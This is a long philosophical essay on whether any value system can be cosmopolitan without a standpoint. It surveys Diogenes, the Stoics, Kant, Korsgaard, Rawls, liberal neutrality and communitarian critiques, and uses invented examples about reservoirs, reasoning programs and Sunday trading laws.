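# Can any value system be cosmopolitan from no particular standpoint?

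## What "cosmopolitan" means and what a neutral definition would have to do

Cosmopolitanism is the view that all human beings belong to one community, whatever their city, nation or religion. The idea is about 2,400 years old. Some philosophers now extend it to animals that can feel, and the AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Cosmopolitan value*, extends it to aliens and machines whose ways of life might at first seem bizarre. This wider scope raises the question of whether anyone can define "all minds" and "their good" without first taking a side.

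A value system is a set of ends and rules that settles what is good, for whom, and how to choose when goods conflict. A standpoint is the particular values, history and way of thinking from which someone judges. A value system is cosmopolitan if it gives weight to minds and ways of life beyond its holder's own group, in principle without limit. The dispute is over whether such a system can ever be more than one standpoint among others.

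People who think a value system can be cosmopolitan from no particular standpoint tend to look at how far the system reaches. Caring about all of humanity surely includes more people than caring only about Athenians. People who think it can't tend to look at where the system came from. The sociologist Calhoun (2003), in *'Belonging' in the cosmopolitan imaginary*, argues that cosmopolitan liberals present their outlook as "a view from nowhere or everywhere" when it belongs to particular, mostly privileged, social positions. Both camps could be right, because reach and origin are different properties. Much of the argument consists of one side answering a point about reach with a point about origin, or the reverse.

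### The word and its types

Diogenes of Sinope was the original Cynic, one of a line of Greek philosophers who scorned convention and tried to live by nature. According to the story, when someone asked him where he came from, he answered *kosmopolitēs*, "citizen of the world". In *The concept of the cosmopolitan in Greek & Roman thought*, Long (2008) thinks that Diogenes probably coined the word, and that it must have sounded close to nonsense in a Greece of several hundred independent city-states. Cicero credits Socrates with much the same reply, in a passage that Sententiae Antiquae's *Diogenes Laertius, 6.63, on Diogenes the Cynic (4th Century BCE)* (2016) places next to the Diogenes story.

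According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), Diogenes apparently meant by his reply that he owed Sinope and its people no special service, and the historical record shows no clear positive commitment beyond that. Denying that one's city has a special claim does not settle whom to serve instead, or what would count as serving them. The Stoics, who learned from the Cynics, answered these questions by treating the cosmos as a city under the law of reason, and later cosmopolitans have given other answers.

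Cosmopolitans share the idea, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's formulation, that all human beings, regardless of political affiliation, are or can and should be citizens of a single community. They disagree about what the members of that community have in common. Moral cosmopolitans say people share duties to help human beings as such, or to promote justice and human rights everywhere. Political cosmopolitans want common institutions but disagree about how strong these should be. Anacharsis Cloots, a radical of the French Revolution, called for abolishing all existing states in favour of one world republic, while Kant asked for a voluntary league without military powers. Cultural cosmopolitans reject exclusive attachment to one culture, enjoy a mixture of cultures, and distrust strong nationalism. Economic cosmopolitans want a single global free market, a view philosophers attack more often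 than they defend.

The common core, then, is that a person's standing does not depend on local membership. Cloots and a free-trader could both accept this while agreeing on almost nothing else.

Thomas Pogge, a philosopher of global justice, offered a more exact definition, which Steinhoff quotes in full in order to attack it in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*. Its first element, individualism, is that the ultimate units of concern are "human beings, or persons", and that families, nations or religions matter only through their members. The second, universality, is that every living human being has this status equally. The third, generality, is that people everywhere must recognise the status, not only the compatriots or fellow believers of the person who has it.

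This definition is much better than a slogan, but it already settles a lot. The phrase "human beings, or persons" treats the two as one group, though a reasoning machine might be a person without being human. "Equally" fixes how much each individual counts. The three elements also leave open what is good for a human being and what to do when one person's good conflicts with another's.

### Four choices behind the word "everyone"

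In March 2014 the government of Casanare, in Colombia, announced that more than 20,000 animals had died in a severe drought. *Beyond Anthropocentrism* (Pepper 2016) cites the case to show that the distribution of resources affects more than human lives. A hypothetical official in such a place has one reservoir and an order to do what is best for everyone.

Someone ordered to distribute water for the good of everyone has to make four choices that the order leaves open before she can open a valve. The first is scope, or whether "everyone" includes the cattle and the wild animals or only the townspeople. The second is goods, or whether what is good for them is staying alive, being comfortable, or getting what they want. The third is weights, or how much each one counts, since a person and a heron might both count but not equally. The fourth is a conflict rule for when there is still too little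 water, such as saving the largest number or helping the worst off first.

In practice, deciding who counts as "everyone" usually depends on a view about what is good. Pepper argues that cosmopolitan theories of justice exist to protect the well-being of individuals, and that sentient animals, those able to have experiences that feel good or bad, have well-being too. By their own standards, then, cosmopolitans must either include those animals or give a reason for excluding them. Pepper's argument leaves out plants, because a drought can damage a plant without anything being worse *for the plant*. That step assumes that only a conscious being has a good of its own. Someone who thinks a tree can flourish without feeling anything would draw the boundary elsewhere, and goodwill towards "everyone" would not settle the disagreement.

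The same disagreement lies behind two terms that philosophers use for the candidates. A moral patient is a being whose interests count for its own sake, whether or not it can act or bargain. An agent is anything that pursues goals, whether or not it feels anything. A newborn baby is plainly a moral patient but barely an agent, while a sufficiently capable program might be an agent without being a moral patient. People disagree about whether agency alone should bring a being within a value system's scope.

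For Pepper, all sentient animals have the same basic status as possible holders of claims, but goods will differ between species: unpolluted saltwater for some dolphins, free speech for some humans, non-exploitative work for working dogs. She leaves for later how much well-being each kind of creature is owed and how to resolve clashes between their fundamental interests. Her account therefore settles the scope and part of the goods, but it doesn't yet tell the official at the reservoir what to do.

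Cosmopolitans who agree about scope still disagree about weights. Strict cosmopolitans hold that the duty to help is no stronger when the needy are compatriots and does not compete with any extra duty to them. Moderate ones accept the worldwide duty but add special duties to fellow citizens. Pogge tried to leave room for partiality in a note to his definition, where he says he can consistently believe that the flourishing of all children is equally important and also that he should show greater concern for his own. Steinhoff objects that things are important only *for someone*, and that to a parent their own children are more important. He grants that all children may have equal worth, and that this is compatible with favouring one's own, but he argues that Pogge's definition is about concern, which requires somebody who is concerned. Pogge could answer that "importance" in his note meant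 worth, a reading Steinhoff considers and allows. The exchange shows that "each counts equally" may be a claim about what beings are worth or an instruction about how to treat them, and a definition of cosmopolitanism needs to specify which is meant.

The conflict rule is the easiest part to assume without stating it. Steinhoff imagines a vote on whether to outlaw certain forms of sexual abuse. A ban would give each of 10 million non-abusing citizens about 100 points of happiness and leave each would-be abuser with about 10. A rival law would permit the abuse and compensate the victims, leaving everyone between 40 and 60. He argues that equal concern for all citizens would oblige people to vote for the rival law, so equal concern must be wrong.

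But the conclusion needs more than equal concern. It also needs the abuser's satisfaction to count among the goods, which plenty of people would deny, and a rule that favours making people equally well off. Suppose the voter adds up the points instead, and everyone gets 50 under the rival law. Each non-abuser then loses 50 points and each abuser gains 40, so the ban wins unless there are more than 12.5 million abusers, which would mean they outnumber everyone else. Adding up points also treats people equally, since each person's points count the same. The example does undermine the phrase "equal concern", mostly by showing that the phrase doesn't determine a verdict until somebody specifies the goods and the conflict rule.

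### Origin, exclusion and ranking

People who doubt that a value system can be neutral usually mean one of three claims, and often move between them without noticing. The *origin claim* is that every value system comes from somewhere. The *exclusion claim* is that every value system leaves out some minds or some goods. The *ranking claim* is that any standard for ranking systems as more or less cosmopolitan itself depends on making the four choices.

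The origin claim is hard to dispute. Calhoun argues that nobody can avoid belonging to social groups, relations or a culture, and that a person who leaves one set of ties enters another. Even Diogenes, when he disowned his city, had to borrow the word for a member of one.

History offers considerable support for the exclusion claim. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that the familiar story of an ever-expanding circle of moral concern counts only the additions. Ancient societies gave great weight to gods, sacred places and other supernatural beings, and modern ethics has dropped nearly all of them. An atheist will answer that there was nobody there to drop. Gwern objects that this assumes what it should prove, since each narrowing of the circle disappears from the record once people declare the excluded party unreal. The atheist may well be right about the gods, but this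 answer still depends on a prior judgement about which beings exist, and that judgement is part of choosing a scope. Exclusion is not logically necessary for every value system, though, because a person could decide to count absolutely everything. The results of that decision are discussed below.

*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online forum about how to do the most good, makes part of the case for the ranking claim. The picture of a circle suggests that beings stand at measurable distances from the centre, so that a bigger circle includes everything a smaller one does. The post points out that no obvious measure of distance would put arbitrary classes of beings in such an order. For example, it is unclear whether a chicken is nearer than a great-great-grandparent, or a river spirit nearer than a chatbot. Without an order, it is also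 unclear what it means to call one circle wider than another.

Accepting the origin claim does not commit anyone to the other two. A system's history does not determine what its content leaves out. A shepherd who has never left one valley may adopt the rule "harm nothing that can suffer", which covers suffering creatures on continents the shepherd has never heard of. A standard with a local origin can also rank things elsewhere. The metre came out of revolutionary France, and it can be used to order Japanese bridges by length. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about the many cosmopolitan writers who held women or other races to be inferior. Their own ideal of world citizenship gives critics the means to expose those views, so the fault was too little cosmopolitanism. Origin can still be a reason for suspicion, because people from one background are likely to share blind spots,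 but a critic has to identify the blind spot. Calhoun tries to do this by arguing that theories which start from separate individuals cannot do justice to the claims of communities. That charge is about goods, and whether it is correct does not depend on where the theories came from.

### Thirty reasoners against forty feelers

The ranking claim needs a separate argument, which we can make with an invented world of 10 humans, who both reason and feel, 30 animals that feel but do not reason, and 20 computer programs that reason but do not feel. System A counts every being that can reason, and System B every being that can feel.

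| | Humans | Animals | Programs | A includes | B includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| After copying the programs | 10 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

By a head count, B is more cosmopolitan at the start because it includes 40 beings and A includes 30. If somebody then copies the programs until there are 60, A includes 70 beings and becomes the more cosmopolitan, although nobody's values have changed. Someone who dislikes this result could treat identical copies as a single mind, which would hold A at 30, but that is itself a decision about scope. They could instead count kinds of being, where A and B tie at two each, but the 30 animals belong to 30 species, and counting each species as a kind would put B ahead. Asking the holders doesn't settle the question either, because each believes their own system already includes everyone who counts.

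The head count fails because it assumes that every being has the same weight. Suppose a judge instead chooses the weights: *h* for a human, *a* for an animal and *p* for a program, none of them negative. At the start A scores 10*h* + 20*p* and B scores 10*h* + 30*a*, so A comes first exactly when 20*p* is greater than 30*a*, that is, when a program weighs more than one and a half times as much as an animal. After the copying, A comes first whenever a program weighs more than half as much as an animal. The ranking therefore depends on *p* and *a*, but A and B disagree about how much a feeling creature matters compared with a reasoning one. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor made a similar objection to measuring how free people are by counting the things they may do, since some freedoms matter more than others.

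One standard that needs no weights ranks a value system as more cosmopolitan than another if it includes everything the other includes, and more. A system that counts all humans is then more cosmopolitan than one that counts only Greeks, however much weight anyone gives to Greeks. This supports the intuition that some views are wider than others. It also shows that the claim that ranking requires weights is, taken strictly, too strong, since a judge can rank two systems without weights when one wholly contains the other.

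But inclusion can't rank A against B, because A leaves out the animals and B leaves out the programs. Copying the programs doesn't change this, which is a merit, but nothing else changes it either. The same problem arises with Gwern's gods, since a society that honours gods and ignores animal suffering is neither wider nor narrower than one that does the opposite.

Economists met this problem when they tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives a person. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, reviews the two simplest methods. Ranking sets by inclusion leads to "severe incompleteness", because in most pairs neither set contains the other. Counting the options ranks every pair, but with "profound arbitrariness". Foster also describes a third approach, for a person who does not yet know which of several preferences she will have when she chooses. One set gives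 her at least as much freedom as another if it does at least as well under all of those preferences. This ranking is complete if only one preference is possible, and it is the same as ranking by inclusion if every logically possible preference is allowed.

Suppose a judge tries to compare value systems fairly by considering every possible way of assigning weights to minds, and ranks one system above another only when that ranking holds under every assignment. If one system includes a being that its rival omits, some assignment puts all the weight on that being, and the rival scores zero under it. The rival therefore can't be ranked above the first system. Only nested systems, where one includes every being the other does and more, can still be ranked, so considering every standpoint at once amounts to ranking by inclusion.

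Ranking value systems by inclusion also produces a clear winner, the system that counts everything. It includes humans, animals, programs, gods and rocks, and it treats every wish as a good, even a sadist's wish to watch others suffer. Few people who call themselves cosmopolitan want such a system, and it would not help the official at the reservoir, because it admits every claim without a rule for choosing among them. Foster notes that preferring larger sets of options presumes that the added options have positive value. Ranking by inclusion needs the same presumption about every added being and wish, and most people would reject it for the sadist's wish.

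A judge can rule out some of the weights. If rocks must weigh nothing, the system that counts everything loses whatever lead the rocks gave it. If an animal that feels must weigh at least as much as a program that doesn't, then 30*a* is always at least 20*p*, so B ranks at least as high as A in the original world under every remaining assignment. After the copying, the judge can no longer rank A and B, because 60 programs outweigh 30 animals under some of the permitted weights and not under others. Each restriction lets the judge rank more pairs, but each is a substantive moral position. Anyone who holds A already rejects the restriction that favored B, which is that feeling weighs at least as much as reason.

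## The Stoics and Kant: a community of all rational beings

The Stoics, the school of philosophy Zeno founded in Athens around 300 BCE, held that gods and humans live in one city, the cosmos, because both can reason. Some two thousand years later, Immanuel Kant argued that one moral law binds every rational being, wherever it lives and whatever its body is like. If either the Stoics or Kant were right, a value system could apply to all rational beings without adopting the standpoint of any one of them.

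### From shared reason to a shared city

Marcus Aurelius states the Stoic argument briefly in his *Meditations*, the private notes he kept as Roman emperor. He reasons that if human beings share intellect, they also share reason, and so also the reason that commands what to do and what not to do. If so, they share a law, which makes them fellow citizens of one political community, and the world is "in a manner a state". He adds that nobody could name any other community to which the whole human race belongs.

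The word "common" is ambiguous here. Two neighbours can have a well in common by sharing one well, or grey hair in common by each having their own. If Marcus means only that each human being has a capacity for reasoning, nothing follows about what they will conclude they should do. Two competent reasoners can follow all the same rules of inference and still reach opposite decisions because they started from different aims. The argument works only if reason is common in the way the well is, with one set of commands for everybody to find.

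The Stoics took human reason to be a fragment of a divine reason that orders the cosmos, and thought a perfect reasoner would agree with that order. In *The Emergence of Natural Law and the Cosmopolis*, Brown (2008) finds a second argument for this view that relies less on theology. The Stoics claimed that only a person with Stoic values can have fully coherent views, which survive any amount of questioning. Brown treats this as a sort of empirical hypothesis and thinks it is still open. The Stoics themselves knew of nobody who had achieved the wisdom this would take.

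The step from a common command to a common law depends on what counts as a law. According to Brown, the early Stoics accepted no exceptionless rules beyond empty ones such as "act virtuously". Health is normally worth pursuing, but if a tyrant were forcing the healthy into a service that would destroy them, a wise person would choose to be sick. The Stoics' law was whatever right reason requires in each situation, so nobody could write it down as a code. Cicero, the Roman statesman who passed the Stoic argument on to later Europe, did try to write one and produced an idealised version of the ancestral laws of Rome, as a critic of cosmopolitanism would expect. The early Stoics avoid that criticism only because they put so little into the law in advance.

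A shared law doesn't make people fellow citizens, either. Aristotle thought natural law holds even between people who have no community with each other, and ships from hostile countries can obey the same rules about lights and right of way. Marcus tries to get from shared law to shared citizenship by remarking that no other community contains the whole human race. But this assumes that the whole human race belongs to some community, which is what he set out to show.

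The Stoics also disagreed about who the citizens were. Chrysippus, who headed the school in the third century BCE, admitted only gods and the wise, so strictly speaking the city had no known human citizens. Roman Stoics admitted every human being, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later revived this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that empire made the doctrine easy for Romans to accept, because they could identify their own country with the world city. Brown finds no good evidence that the earliest Stoics favoured using the doctrine this way.

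For a Stoic only virtue is good, and food, health and money are "indifferent", meaning that a person can live well with or without them. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marcus Aurelius* points out that Marcus seems to describe the common good in terms of these indifferent things, so serving it includes feeding the hungry. He denied that one citizen's good ever conflicts with the city's, because he believed that a provident intelligence designed the whole and every part of it. He repeatedly contrasted this belief with that of the Epicureans, a rival school, who thought that the world was atoms colliding at random. A reader who sides with the Epicureans loses the Stoic answer to conflict, since nothing then guarantees that what benefits the city won't ruin a citizen.

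### Kant's law for every rational being

Kant kept the universal law but derived its authority from the beings who must obey it. His basic test in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) is to act only on a policy that one could also will everyone to adopt. A man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep fails this test. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and the policy would defeat itself. A second version, the formula of humanity, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here is a technical term for the capacity to set ends through rational choice, as Birch (2019) explains in *The place of animals in Kantian ethics*. Kant's ethics centres on reason, and on human beings only if they happen to be the one rational species on Earth.

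Kant calls the resulting community the kingdom of ends. In this ideal, every rational being both makes the moral law and lives under it, and pursues its own ends only in ways that fit with laws everyone could make. Membership doesn't depend on having a human body or on being imperfect in human ways. In *Kant Starter Package*, Englert quotes the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant calls the moral law a law of duty for every "finite rational being" and a law of holiness for a perfect one.

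Kant's political cosmopolitanism is far narrower. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he limits people's rights as citizens of the earth to hospitality. A stranger may arrive in a foreign country and seek contact or trade, and the inhabitants may not treat him as an enemy for it. They may turn him away if this doesn't destroy him, and he has no right to stay as a guest without a special agreement. Kant used the rule against European trading powers, which in his view treated visiting a country as conquering it. He based the right on the fact that people share the surface of a globe, so they can't spread out for ever and must put up with one another. A rational visitor from another planet would belong to the kingdom of ends, but this argument wouldn't give it a right to visit the earth.

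Near the end of his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can think only aloud, awake or asleep, alone or in company. He concludes that unless they were all "as pure as angels" they could not live at peace or respect one another. Cohen (2008), in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, takes the lesson to be about human beings, whose habit of hiding their thoughts is both a symptom of their malice and a partial remedy for it. Cohen allows that the aliens might develop other manners, so that telling someone he is ugly would not be rude, but reads Kant as assuming that they resemble humans in everything except that they cannot hide their thoughts.

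These aliens could not make the false promise, because the borrower would announce his plan as he formed it. So Kant's law could bind both species yet give them different duties, and nobody can work out those duties without knowing what the beings are like. Kant admits in the same book that describing the character of the human species would require comparing it with another rational species, and that we have no experience of one. Clark (2026), in *Kant's Aliens*, also quotes his remark that we can't think of any suitable form for a rational being except the human one.

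### Why reason might not be one standpoint among others

A Roman and a Persian can each step back from their customs and ask whether to keep them. Kantians think that nobody can step back from reasoning in the same way, because stepping back to ask what to do is itself reasoning. They claim that every standpoint from which a being could ask what to do already includes some of the same commitments, which is a different kind of neutrality from a view from nowhere.

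The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed this thought into an argument that starts from a person's own ends and arrives at everyone's. In Birch's reconstruction it has four premises:

1. Nobody can rationally decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good.
2. Nobody can take their ends to be good without supposing that they, as rational agents, give those ends value by choosing them. (Most ends are just things people happen to want, and wanting something does not make it good.)
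3. A being that gives value to ends by choosing them has fundamental value itself.
4. Nobody can claim this value as a rational agent and deny it to other rational agents.

It follows that anyone who rationally pursues anything must value all rational beings. Suppose a woman decides to learn the cello. Nothing about cellos obliges anyone to play them, so if she thinks playing is worth the trouble, she must be treating her own considered choice as what makes it worthwhile. Her neighbour, who is learning to weld, can make considered choices too, so she can't consistently treat his projects as worthless.

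Birch doubts the first premise, since he thinks he could regard eating a cake as bad and eat it anyway without being any less rational. But the fourth premise matters most for cosmopolitanism. The cellist may reply that her choice makes playing valuable *to her*, and the welder's choice makes welding valuable *to him*. These claims are consistent, and they give neither person a reason to help the other. Steinhoff objected to Pogge in much the same way, arguing that things are important only for someone. To answer this objection, Korsgaard needs the cellist to regard her ends as good absolutely, in a way that gives other people reasons too, and it isn't obvious that taking up an instrument commits her to that.

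Birch also notes that the conclusion is conditional. Someone who doesn't value all rational beings could accept that rational action requires doing so, and conclude that he is incapable of rational action in Korsgaard's sense.

### The being that declines to be an agent

In 2006 the philosopher David Enoch used this kind of indifference to object to constitutivism, the view that the norms of reason and morality follow from what it is to be an agent. In Korsgaard's version, to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, a process she calls self-constitution. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that aim. If a philosopher tells it that its movements don't qualify as actions, it replies that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead.

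In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) explains the objection by comparing agency to chess. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play. Someone who likes pushing the pieces around loses nothing he wanted when he learns that this isn't chess. If agency is like chess, its rules bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and the rules can't supply that reason.

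Ferrero answers that agency isn't like chess. Playing any game is a way of acting, so leaving one game for another never takes one out of agency. A player can also ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but asking whether agency is worth it is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent who argues with philosophers is giving and asking for reasons, as agents do. A being with no interest in reasons might happen to make the same noises, but Ferrero thinks this would trouble constitutivists no more than a parrot trained to recite the objection.

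Enoch's fallback is a being that can't leave the game of agency but plays it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero replies that people can go through the motions of chess for an ulterior purpose, but that only an agent can pretend to be an agent. A constitutivist could also concede that there is no reason to be an agent but hold that agents still have reasons, just as humans have a reason to avoid poison without needing a reason to be human.

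Ferrero concedes that beings wholly indifferent to agency can exist and that his reply disarms the sceptic without refuting him. He defines agency thinly, as the capacity to shape one's conduct in response to reasons and to take part in giving and asking for them, and he leaves aside whether any substantive norms follow from it.

This limits how much his defence helps Korsgaard. Perhaps nobody can argue their way out of agency in the thin sense. But a being could deliberate carefully, revise its plans when the evidence changes, and explain them to anyone who asked, while still regarding other reasoners as tools or obstacles. One example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that wants only paperclips. Such a being is not a parrot, and it doesn't need to reject agency, because it can reject the fourth premise and keep everything it cares about.

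### Animals and the extra premise

Kant's moral community excludes creatures that feel but do not reason. In his view, a man who tortures a dog does not wrong the dog but violates a duty to himself, because cruelty dulls the fellow feeling that helps him treat people well. Birch objects that this makes the duty depend on a psychological accident, since a person incapable of empathy has none to dull.

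Newborn babies don't reason either. Korsgaard answers that an infant is a being at a certain stage of life, not a separate kind of being, but this reply doesn't cover dogs, which never become reasoners. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, summarises the separate argument for animals that she made in her book *Fellow Creatures*. She argues that people regard themselves as ends in two senses. In the active sense, they see themselves as able to make laws for themselves and others through their choices. In the passive sense, they see themselves as creatures whose good is worth pursuing simply because things can be good or bad for them. Things can be good or bad for other animals too, so people must also treat their good as absolutely valuable. Sebo (2019), in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, describes the result as a moral law that humans make together and that gives animals rights.

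The newer version of the argument adds a premise. In the older version, the cellist had to value herself only as someone who chooses, but now she must also value herself as someone who feels. According to Birch, Korsgaard's reason is that people have to see their options as good before they choose among them, and many options, such as food, sex, comfort and freedom from pain, are good for us as animals.

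Birch imagines an orthodox Kantian who accepts that people must see their options as good in advance but still rejects the new premise. Food and freedom from pain keep a person fit to reason, so the Kantian could value them for that alone. Sex for enjoyment is harder to explain this way, but many rational people, including Kant, have seen no good in it. A reasoner like the Vulcans of *Star Trek* may be austere and even arbitrary, but it can still act rationally. Birch grants that we can and often do value ourselves as feeling creatures, but Korsgaard has to show that we must. He seems right. Most people care about their own pain for more than its effect on their thinking, so Korsgaard's argument can persuade them, but it can't persuade a reasoner that feels nothing.

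The three views fill in the four choices as follows.

| | Marcus Aurelius | Kant | Korsgaard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All human beings, with the gods | Every rational being | Every sentient being |
| Goods | Virtue, and a fair share of "indifferent" things such as food | Rational choice, and the ends people may permissibly choose | Each creature's functioning well according to its nature |
| Weights | Equal citizens | Equal dignity | No ranking of creatures |
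| Conflict rule | Providence prevents real conflict | Never use anyone merely as a means | Never add up goods across creatures |

The last column differs from utilitarianism, which also counts by sentience but adds up pleasures and pains across creatures. Korsgaard holds that everything important is important *to* someone, and that there is no point of view from which to rank creatures by importance. The official at the reservoir therefore can't declare the townspeople more important than the cattle or settle the matter by totalling the thirst on each side. She has duties to all of them but no procedure for dividing the water. Korsgaard accepts a version of this difficulty, since she thinks people can't treat all animals as their moral standards require.

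Korsgaard's view also isn't simply a wider version of Kant's. Kant would include the invented world's 20 programs that reason without feeling. Korsgaard thinks only beings with conscious selves have a final good, so the programs would have no good for anyone to protect, even if they could help make the law. If she leaves them out, each view includes beings the other excludes, so we can't rank the two views by inclusion to decide which is more cosmopolitan.

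### A reasoner with strange goals

Suppose one of those programs wants only to count the craters on the Moon. For Kant, this odd goal is no reason to exclude it, because its standing depends on its capacity to choose, not on what it chooses. If it really can set its own ends, humans may not treat it merely as an instrument, even if it never comes to like music or friendship. It may pursue its goal, but it also has duties, such as not lying to astronomers to get time on their telescope.

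Whether the program would keep to this depends on the fourth premise. If the premise is sound, the program reasons wrongly when it lies, and a patient astronomer could in principle show it the mistake. If the premise fails, the program can follow every step of the argument, agree that it values its own project, and go on lying without making any error by its own standards. Humans who follow Kant would still owe it honesty, with no assurance of getting any in return.

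## The liberal state that claims not to take sides

Kant tried to show that every reasoner already owes something to all the others. In the 1970s and 1980s, a group of liberal political philosophers took up the more modest question of whether one set of laws could be fair to everyone in a country without relying on anyone's idea of a good life. Catholics, atheists and people who care mostly about their hobbies live under the same laws, and no argument is likely to bring them to agree on how to live.

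Liberal neutrality is the principle that the state should not favour one conception of the good over another. A conception of the good is a view of what makes a life worth living, such as a religion or an ideal of independence. Communitarian critics hold that communities form people and their values, and that nobody can understand either apart from those communities. They suspect that liberal neutrality is itself one community's idea of how to live, presented as everybody's.

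### Rules chosen in ignorance

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the most influential account in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In a thought experiment called the original position, he asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, sex, race, talents or religion, or what they care about most. Each wants to do as well as possible for herself, but she can't shape the rules in her own favour. A farmer can't insist on a grain subsidy if she doesn't know that she is a farmer.

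Someone who doesn't know what she wants needs some other basis for choosing. Rawls therefore gives the parties a list of primary goods, which he thinks people want whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. He argues that they would choose two principles. The first, which takes priority, gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off most and are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach.

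Suppose 90% of the population belong to one church. A party who votes to establish it has nine chances in ten of gaining a little, and one in ten of losing the freedom to practise her own religion, which may be the most important thing in her life. Rawls thinks nobody who took her religion seriously would take that gamble, so the parties choose equal liberty of conscience without judging which religion is true.

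The set-up still settles scope, goods, weights and a conflict rule. It covers the members of one society, measures their good in primary goods, and gives each member equal weight, since any party might turn out to be any citizen. When claims clash, liberties come first and the interests of the worst-off come next. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that the list of primary goods already favours some ways of life. Money and options help a person carry out an individual plan, but do much less for someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a close community where everybody pursues the same ideal.

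Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, based his case for state neutrality on equal respect. In *The Politics of Recognition*, Taylor explains that Dworkin separates commitments about the ends of life from a commitment to deal fairly with one another whatever our ends are. For Dworkin, only the commitment to fair dealing may unite a liberal society. If legislators set out to make citizens virtuous by one definition of virtue, they tell everyone who rejects that definition that their view is worth less than their neighbours'. Majority support doesn't remove the insult, because the insult is that the majority ranks the minority's view below its own.

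Bruce Ackerman, in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), turned neutrality into a rule for conversations. He imagines a spaceship whose passengers reach a new world with a limited supply of manna, which can be made into anything. Each must justify her share to anyone who asks, without arguing that her conception of the good is better than the questioner's or that she is intrinsically superior. She may say "I am at least as good as you, so I should get at least as much," but not "I should get more because I will build cathedrals." The rule is neutral about ends but not about who counts as a citizen, since citizenship depends on being able to take part in these conversations, and Ackerman accepted that a talking ape would have a firmer claim to it than a human being who could never converse.

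### One Sunday law, three kinds of neutrality

In 1961 the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that closed shops on Sundays, which Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia had challenged. They already closed on Saturdays for the Sabbath, so they could trade only five days a week while their competitors could trade six. Whether the law was neutral depends on which of three meanings of "neutral" is used.

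A law has neutrality of justification if legislators can defend it without claiming that one conception of the good is better than another. The same Sunday closing law could fail this test if it is justified as honouring the Lord's day and pass if it is justified as giving workers and their families the same day off, and the Court accepted a justification of the second kind.

Neutrality of effect requires that a law make no way of life harder to follow, or less likely to keep its followers, than any other. The Sunday law fails this test whatever its justification, because it leaves the Jewish shopkeepers five trading days a week and their competitors six.

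The political philosopher Alan Patten defends neutrality of treatment, which depends on how far the state's policies accommodate each group compared with the others. The Sunday law fails this test too, since it fits the Christian week and not the Jewish one. A law that let each shop choose its closing day would pass, but it might still not be neutral in effect. If most customers like to shop on Saturdays, a shop that closes then will earn less.

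| | Justification | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday closing, to honour the Lord's day | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Sunday closing, for a common day off | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Each shop picks its closing day | Passes | Passes | May fail |

Hardly anyone defends neutrality of effect. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls abandons it as impracticable because any set of basic institutions influences which ways of life gain followers. For example, some people will leave a sect if they are free to do so. He keeps neutrality of aim, which is closely related to neutrality of justification and requires that the state do nothing intended to favour one whole view of life over another.

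Patten thinks a government needs more than good intentions and neutral reasons to be neutral. Its ministers could establish a church for the purely secular reason that shared worship keeps the peace, and a dissenter would still have to pay for a church she rejects. His own test also has a weakness, because the result depends on which groups one compares. The law that lets shops choose their closing day is even-handed between Jews and Christians, but it does not accommodate a shopkeeper whose ideal is to work every day, and the comparison would leave him out unless he complained.

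### A self without commitments

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), the American philosopher Michael Sandel criticized Rawls's account of the people behind the veil of ignorance. These people don't know what they care about, yet Rawls expects real citizens to accept the principles they choose as their own. According to Sandel, that makes sense only if a person is separate from her ends, so that she could exchange all of them and remain herself. Rawls does write that the self is prior to its ends. On this view, being someone's daughter or belonging to a people is something a person has and could give up.

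Sandel replies that people often discover such ties instead of choosing them, and can't always give them up without becoming someone else. A person without any would have preferences but no character from which to judge them, so she would not be ideally free. If he is right, the original position depends on a disputed and unattractive picture of what people are.

He also finds a conflict in Rawls's theory. Rawls treats natural talents as a common asset, so a gifted surgeon may earn more than others only if this helps the worst-off. The surgeon could object that this uses her as a means to other people's ends. The obvious answer is that the poor are not simply "other people", because she and they belong to a community with a claim on her gifts. But someone who holds that all her ties are optional can't give that answer.

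Rawls answered the first argument by saying that the original position is only a device for reasoning. Someone who argues behind the veil is no more committed to a theory of the self than an actor who plays Macbeth is committed to being a king. Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), adds that liberals need to claim only that no particular end is exempt from question, not that a self could have no ends at all. A woman raised in a strict sect can question its teachings while relying on her love for her sister, and question that love at another time. Sandel allows that people can reflect on their history and gain some distance from it, so the two positions are closer than their slogans suggest.

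Taylor warned both sides against confusing the question of whether communities form individuals with the question of whether individual rights should come before collective goals, a mistake described in *Arguing from Identity* (Sadian, 2009). Either answer to the first is compatible with either answer to the second. Someone who thinks that a person without a community is hardly a person may want strong individual rights precisely because communities can oppress the people they form. Even if Sandel's account of the self is correct, a legislature can't decide from it alone whether to put individual rights first.

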